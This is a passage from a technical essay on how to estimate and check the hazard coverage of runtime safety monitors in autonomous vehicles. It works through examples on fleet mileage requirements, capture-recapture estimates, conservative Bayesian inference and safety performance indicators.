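Finding new inputs is even harder if the monitor uses a network that someone else trained on a huge collection of web images. The network may have learned to recognise kangaroos from that collection even if the developers removed animals from their own data. The test result is then a fair guide to unlisted hazards that are common on the web, but probably too optimistic for objects that did not exist when the images were collected. Developers can search the collection if it is public, but checking millions of images for everything that resembles a hazard is difficult. They can also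 build test objects that cannot be in the collection, but these may not resemble the hazards that cars will meet.

A network originally trained on many images of kangaroos may represent them as clearly different from cars. This helps a monitor that compares each image with ordinary road scenes, but a monitor that flags only what is unfamiliar to the network may miss the kangaroos. Evaluators therefore have to say whether a hazard is new to the developers' data, to the network's original training data, or to both.

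### What a limited claim is worth

Defenders of coverage testing can accept all these objections and make the narrower claim that the monitor flags 98% of the listed hazards in time, that unlisted hazards make up an estimated 3% of episodes, and that coverage of those is unknown. SOTIF similarly sorts scenarios by whether they are known or unknown, and safe or hazardous. Kodiak, an autonomous vehicle developer, considers conventional testing effective for known scenarios. Burton argues that measuring failure rates directly will usually not be enough, and that a safety case should also include other kinds of evidence, such as analysis of the model's weaknesses.

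The narrower claim can still support a useful calculation. Suppose a car meets 100 hazards in 100,000 hours, 97 of them from listed classes. The model fails on 20% of the listed hazards, the monitor catches 98% of those failures in time, and every reaction to a caught failure succeeds. In the worst case, the model fails on all three unlisted hazards and the monitor detects none of those failures.

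| Dangerous events in 100,000 hours | Without a monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Listed hazards | 19.4 | 0.4 |
| Unlisted hazards, worst case | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Total | 22.4 | 3.4 |

Even in the worst case, the monitor prevents about 85% of the dangerous events. This figure depends on the estimate of u, which requires at least one random sample of hazards from real driving and cannot rely on the monitor itself. Sahu and Carlan recommend a runtime monitor as protection against inputs that the tests did not cover, but developers cannot assume that it works on those inputs while they are still trying to establish whether it does.

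The table also shows that further work would help most on the unlisted hazards. They could be causing up to 3 dangerous events per 100,000 hours, while raising coverage of the listed hazards from 98% to 99% would prevent another 0.2.

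## Can a coverage figure be checked in operation?

Suppose cars meet one hazard per 1,000 hours of driving. To support a coverage of 99% with 95% confidence, the monitor must flag 299 hazards in time without a miss, which would take about 299,000 hours of driving. A single car driving nonstop would need 34 years and, at an average of 25 miles per hour, would cover about 7.5 million miles.

Ten years ago, no self-driving fleet had come close to that. Google's cars had covered 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015, enough to meet about 52 hazards at the rate assumed here. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applies the same formula to deaths, which are much rarer. Human drivers in the United States cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show that they cause no more than that, self-driving cars would have to cover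 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night.

The robotaxi company Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. In an earlier update, it reported driving more than 4 million miles a week, a pace at which it would cover 7.5 million miles in less than two weeks. A developer with 100 cars on the road for eight hours a day would need just over a year to cover the same distance.

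Other checks require more driving. If the model fails on only 20% of hazards, collecting 299 failures takes five times the distance, about 37 million miles. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that estimating a rate to within 20% requires about 96 events, which for deaths means 8.8 billion miles. A monitor that misses 1% of hazards would have to encounter about 9,600 of them to produce 96 misses. That would take about 240 million miles, nearly as far as Waymo's cars have driven.

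### Misses that leave no record

A large fleet drives enough hours for such a check, but its logs don't list the hazards it met. If the monitor misses a ladder in the road and the wheels happen to pass on either side of it, there is no flag, no crash and no report.

Self-driving car operators in the US must report any physical contact that results, or allegedly results, in damage, injury or death. This rule doesn't cover the ladder case, but it does cover very minor collisions. In 41% of the crashes that Waymo analysed for severity, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph.

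Crash reports can overstate coverage because they leave out missed hazards that did no harm. Suppose a monitor flags 980 hazards in time and the fleet reports two crashes with hazards it missed. Coverage then appears to be 980/982, or 99.8%. If the monitor also missed 38 hazards that did no harm, it missed 40 in total, 20 times as many as were reported, and its true coverage is 96.1%.

The flags need checking too, because some are false alarms and some come too late. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes how an assessor could judge each decision of a car's safety monitor. If the monitor let the car continue and nothing else intervened, the recording shows whether that was safe. But if the monitor made the car brake, a safe outcome doesn't prove that braking was necessary. The assessor must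 reconstruct what would have happened if the monitor hadn't intervened, including how other road users would have reacted, and the result depends on the simulation.

In one example, a log contains 50,000 decisions, of which 49,996 were correct, two were false alarms and two were misses. The monitor's accuracy is 99.992%, but its coverage depends on how many of the decisions called for an intervention. If only ten did, the monitor missed two of them and its coverage on single decisions is 80%.

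### Searching the recordings

A second sensor or a larger model that runs offline can search for hazards that the monitor missed. The offline model has no deadline and can use later images. A mattress, for example, is easy to recognise once it fills half the picture, and the evaluator can then trace it back to the image in which it first appeared. This works only if the cars record continuously, since a camera that records only after hard braking may have no footage of the missed hazard.

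Comparing two systems reveals only the hazards on which they differ. In *Continuous Improvement of Driving Automation*, Selva Kumar (2024) compared two driving systems in a simulator to identify dangerous situations. In one simulated town, both systems missed the same bicycle, so comparing them could not reveal that hazard.

People can check a random sample of recordings for hazards the monitor missed, but hazards are so rare that they will find almost none. Suppose a fleet drives 100,000 hours and meets 100 hazards, of which the monitor misses 20. In a random sample of 1,000 hours, reviewers will find 0.2 misses on average. If they find none, the 95% upper confidence limit on the number of misses is still about 300 in 100,000 hours, three times the number of hazards.

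Reviewing a larger share of the suspicious recordings is more efficient. The offline model might flag 1,000 suspicious hours, and reviewers could watch all of those and a sample of 1,000 from the remaining 99,000. Each miss found in the first group counts once, while each one in the second counts 99 times. The estimate is unbiased if the reviewers recognise every hazard they see, but a single miss found in the second group changes it greatly.

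In *NVIDIA Halos Safety Evaluation Framework*, Topan, Anand and colleagues say that the automatic analysers at the chip maker Nvidia typically report too much rather than too little, and that human reviewers then separate true failures from harmless events. This review removes false reports but cannot recover failures that the analysers missed.

Evaluators could also estimate the number of misses from reported crashes. If 5% of misses lead to a reported crash, three reported crashes give an estimate of 60 misses, but with so few crashes the 95% interval runs from about 12 to 175. The 5% is also a guess, and it changes with traffic, because a swerving car is more likely to hit another on a busy road.

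### Capture–recapture

Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and counting how many fish in a second catch are marked. Evaluators can treat the hazards the monitor flags as the first catch and those an independent review finds as the second. Suppose the monitor flags 80 real hazards in time and the review finds 50, including 40 that the monitor flagged.

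| | Review finds it | Review misses it |
|---|---|---|
| **Monitor flags it in time** | 40 | 40 |
| **Monitor misses it** | 10 | Unknown |

The estimated number of hazards is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m = 80 × 50 / 40 = 100

where n₁ and n₂ are the two counts and m is the overlap. The unknown cell is therefore 10, and coverage is 80 of 100, or 80%. The same figure follows directly from the review, since the monitor flagged 40 of the 50 hazards that the review found. With only 50 hazards to go by, the exact 95% interval runs from 66% to 90%.

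The method assumes that the review is equally likely to find hazards that the monitor flagged and hazards that it missed. Suppose the fleet also met 30 hazards in fog so thick that neither the monitor nor the review could detect them. All three known counts stay the same, but the total rises to 130 hazards and the true coverage is only 62%. Conversely, if the review uses a lidar that is especially good at finding hazards that cameras miss, the overlap will be too small and the coverage estimate too low.

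Splitting the data into classes removes some of this dependence. Suppose the same counts divide as follows:

| | Monitor | Review | Both | Estimated hazards | Estimated coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 60 | 40 | 36 | 67 | 90% |
| Night | 20 | 10 | 4 | 50 | 40% |
| Total | 80 | 50 | 40 | 117 | 69% |

Both channels do worse at night, so the combined calculation overstated their performance. The night estimate is very uncertain, however, because it depends on just four shared hazards. A third channel would let evaluators test whether some pairs overlap too much, but it would not reveal hazards that all three miss.

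The review must also be independent of the monitor in practice. If reviewers watch only clips that the monitor has flagged, it will have flagged every hazard they find, and the estimated coverage will be 100%. If the monitor flagged 40 of 50 hazards and reviewers mistake ten harmless objects for hazards it missed, the estimate drops from 80% to 67%.

### Combining the corpus with field evidence

Field data have a realistic mix of hazards, which a corpus lacks, but they don't show how many hazards the monitor missed. Coverage measured on the corpus, where the hazards are known, can be used to estimate that number. Suppose the monitor flags 95 debris hazards and 50 fog hazards in service, and its coverage in the corpus was 95% for debris and 50% for fog. Dividing the flags by the coverage gives an estimated 100 hazards of each kind and an overall coverage of 72.5%. Weighting the two coverage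 figures by the number of flags would give 79.5%, which is too high because the monitor's log underrepresents the hazards it is bad at detecting. The correction assumes that coverage within each class is the same in service as in the corpus.

Adding the two sets of results together can hide a problem. If the monitor covered 190 of 200 episodes in the corpus and 40 of 50 in a field review, the pooled figure is 92%. But the gap between 95% and 80% is unlikely to be due to chance, so the corpus was probably easier than the road. Counting each corpus episode as a tenth of a field episode gives 84%, but the data provide no basis for choosing that weight.

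Conservative Bayesian inference uses earlier evidence more cautiously. Peter Bishop, Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and others developed it in research on software reliability. Zhao, Salako and colleagues applied it to autonomous vehicles in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020). An ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a complete prior distribution for the miss rate, but here the assessor states only what the evidence supports, for example 90% confidence that the monitor misses at most 0.1% of hazards. The method then considers every prior that fits this statement and reports the lowest confidence that any of them would give after the test.

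If the monitor flags n independent hazards in time without a miss, that lowest confidence is

a × (1 − t)ⁿ / [a × (1 − t)ⁿ + (1 − a) × (1 − b)ⁿ]

Here t is the target miss rate (0.1%), a is the prior confidence that the monitor meets it (90%), and the assessor wants to rule out miss rates above b (say, 1%). In the worst case, a good monitor only just meets the target and a bad one only just exceeds 1%, so the two are hardest to tell apart.

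With these numbers, 83 hazards without a miss are enough for 95% confidence, compared with 299 without the earlier evidence. If the prior confidence is only 50%, 326 are needed, which means that weak evidence from a corpus does not reduce the testing needed under this method.

If the assessor also assumes that the miss rate cannot be below 0.01%, a single miss raises the number of hazards needed from 83 to 539, including the miss. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, likewise found that each further failure requires significantly more testing.

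They also warn that testing can be futile if the assessor starts with too little confidence, because good results will eventually lower it. Salako and Muhammad show how this can happen when successive outcomes may depend on one another. In their example, any doubt about independence makes the worst-case confidence rise at first and then fall towards zero as the failure-free record grows. A very long run without failures could mean that the monitor is good or that it has only operated in easy conditions, and the method accounts for the second possibility.

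Their main result is that the conservative method can give too much confidence when logs record a failure but not whether it was a miss or a false alarm. In one scenario, a monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then one error. An assessor who knows which type of error it was needs about 10 trillion more correct decisions to regain 95% confidence, roughly 1,000 times as many as one who doesn't know. Under a weaker assumption about how rare each type of error can be, no number is enough. A fleet's logs should therefore record misses and false alarms separately.

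The analysis counts individual decisions without applying a deadline. Salako and Muhammad leave time limits on safety actions to future work, so an assessor using the method for C(T) must first decide for each episode whether the flag came in time.

### After an update or a change of area

Salako and Muhammad say their results apply only between significant software updates or changes in the operating environment, unless the analysis explicitly allows for the change. Retraining the model or moving the monitor's threshold can change which hazards the monitor misses, and operating in a new city can expose the system to different hazards.

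Frequent updates leave little time to collect evidence on each version of the software. If a company updates its software every six weeks, a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week meets about 960 hazards with each version. If the monitor flags all of them in time, the lower limit on coverage is 99.7%. A fleet of 100 cars that drive eight hours a day meets only about 34 hazards, so the lower limit is at most 91.6%, even if the monitor flags every one in time.

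Developers can still replay recordings of old hazards through the new version, but the replay is realistic only until the point where the original car or driver reacted. The recordings also favour hazards that the old monitor flagged, so the new monitor may appear to lose coverage even if it misses different hazards rather than more of them.

Developers can carry over some of their confidence in the old version to the new one if they have reason to believe that the update did not increase the miss rate. Suppose they were 95% confident that the old version missed at most 1% of hazards, and are 90% confident that the new one is at least as good. They can then be at least 85% confident that the new version misses at most 1%. Using this as the prior in the formula above, they need 120 new hazards without a miss to be 95% confident that it misses at most 2%. They would need 149 without the old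 evidence, which therefore saves about a fifth of the testing.

A company can also limit how far ahead its claim extends. Salako and Muhammad describe work by Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini on "confidence bootstrapping", in which a small fleet first gathers evidence about a short period ahead and the company then expands in stages. A less cautious calculation than theirs shows why the period matters. If every miss rate is equally likely at first and the monitor then flags 299 hazards without a miss, the probability that it flags all of the next 30 is 91%, but this falls to 9% for the next 3,000.

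### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600, a US safety standard for autonomous products, calls for developers to keep checking the assumptions behind their safety argument using safety performance indicators, measurements that each relate to a particular claim in the safety case. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) explains that the standard's definition of a loss includes damage to property and the environment as well as harm to people.

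For a monitor, developers could choose an indicator for each quantity in the risk calculation:

| Assumption | Possible indicator | Main gap in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards per hour | Real hazards per 1,000 hours | Hazards that neither the monitor nor the review finds |
| Model failure rate | Share of known hazards on which the model fails | The same hazards |
| Coverage, C(T) | Share of the review's hazards flagged in time | The same hazards |
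| Success of the reaction | Share of fallback activations that end safely | Harm that happens away from the car |
| False alarm rate | Flags without a hazard per hour | Flags that reviewers misjudge |

The reaction is much easier to check than coverage, because every activation leaves a record. Koopman gives the example of a fallback that a safety case assumes will work 99% of the time but that works only 90% of the time, so it fails ten times as often as assumed. The overall rate of dangerous events is then about 74% higher than assumed if the monitor's coverage is 90%, and ten times as high if coverage is perfect.

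A hundred activations are usually enough to distinguish a fallback that works 99% of the time from one that works 90% of the time. The first has a 0.3% chance of failing five or more times in 100, while the second has a 98% chance. False alarms add to the evidence because they also activate the fallback. But braking on an empty road is easier than braking for a real hazard, so developers should count false alarms and real hazards separately.

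Checking a coverage figure in operation also requires deciding which outcomes count as safe. A robotaxi that stops because it cannot handle a situation may avoid a crash but block a fire engine, and an indicator that counted only crashes would record that stop as a success. Koopman and Widen cite 74 reports from San Francisco's fire department of robotaxis interfering with its work. None definitively showed harm to a person, but the delays and distractions put people at risk.

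The indicators' thresholds also need adjustment. Selva Kumar's system detected some dangerous situations, such as driving too close to the vehicle ahead, but it missed others and raised false alarms. The thesis recommends tuning the thresholds to the driving system through tests.

Topan and colleagues say that once a feature is on the market, Nvidia uses customers' driving data to check whether failure rates and driving conditions match what developers assumed.

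### Monitoring with few labels

A coverage indicator requires people to keep judging episodes, which is expensive. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs fewer human labels. It tracks a deployed model's average error since release and raises an alarm when there is strong evidence that this average exceeds the original error by more than a set tolerance.

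A second model labels most of the new data, and the method uses a small set of true labels to correct its mistakes. In its simplest form,

estimated error = error according to the second model + average correction from the true labels

For coverage, the "error" would be the share of hazards that the monitor misses. Suppose the second model's labels give a miss rate of 8%, but in the episodes that people have checked, the true rate is 3 percentage points higher than the rate from its labels. The corrected estimate is then 11%. This correction makes the estimate right on average even if the second model is poor, though a poor model makes it less precise. The method can also be set to rely less on the second model when its labels are less useful.

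The method guarantees a limit on the probability of ever raising a false alarm, however often anyone checks it. Zhang and colleagues set this limit at 25% in most experiments. They give no comparable guarantee that the method will detect a harmful change within a given time.

One test gradually added noise to a classifier's input images, with one true label and 15 unlabelled images at each step. The average error passed the tolerated level at step 600. The new method raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with about 800 for a method that used only the true labels. A method without any true labels raised no alarm. In another test, a language model began to receive harder questions. Its average error passed the tolerated level at step 280, and the alarms came at about steps 500 and 530.

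The gain over using the true labels alone is modest, and both methods are slow for rare events. If each sample were a hazard and the delay were again 160 steps, the fleet would encounter 2,560 hazards between the change and the alarm. At one hazard per 1,000 hours, that would take 2.56 million hours, or about 16 weeks for a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week. The true labels would also have to come from a random sample of hazards, so the method does not solve the problem of misses that nobody finds.

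Averaging the miss rate since release adds a further delay. Suppose a monitor misses 2% of its first 1,000 hazards and then, after a change in the traffic, starts to miss 10%. If the alarm level is 4%, the average reaches it only after about 333 more hazards, even if every miss is known. Developers can shorten this delay by restarting the average after each known change, such as a software update or a move to a new city, but they can't do this for changes they haven't noticed.
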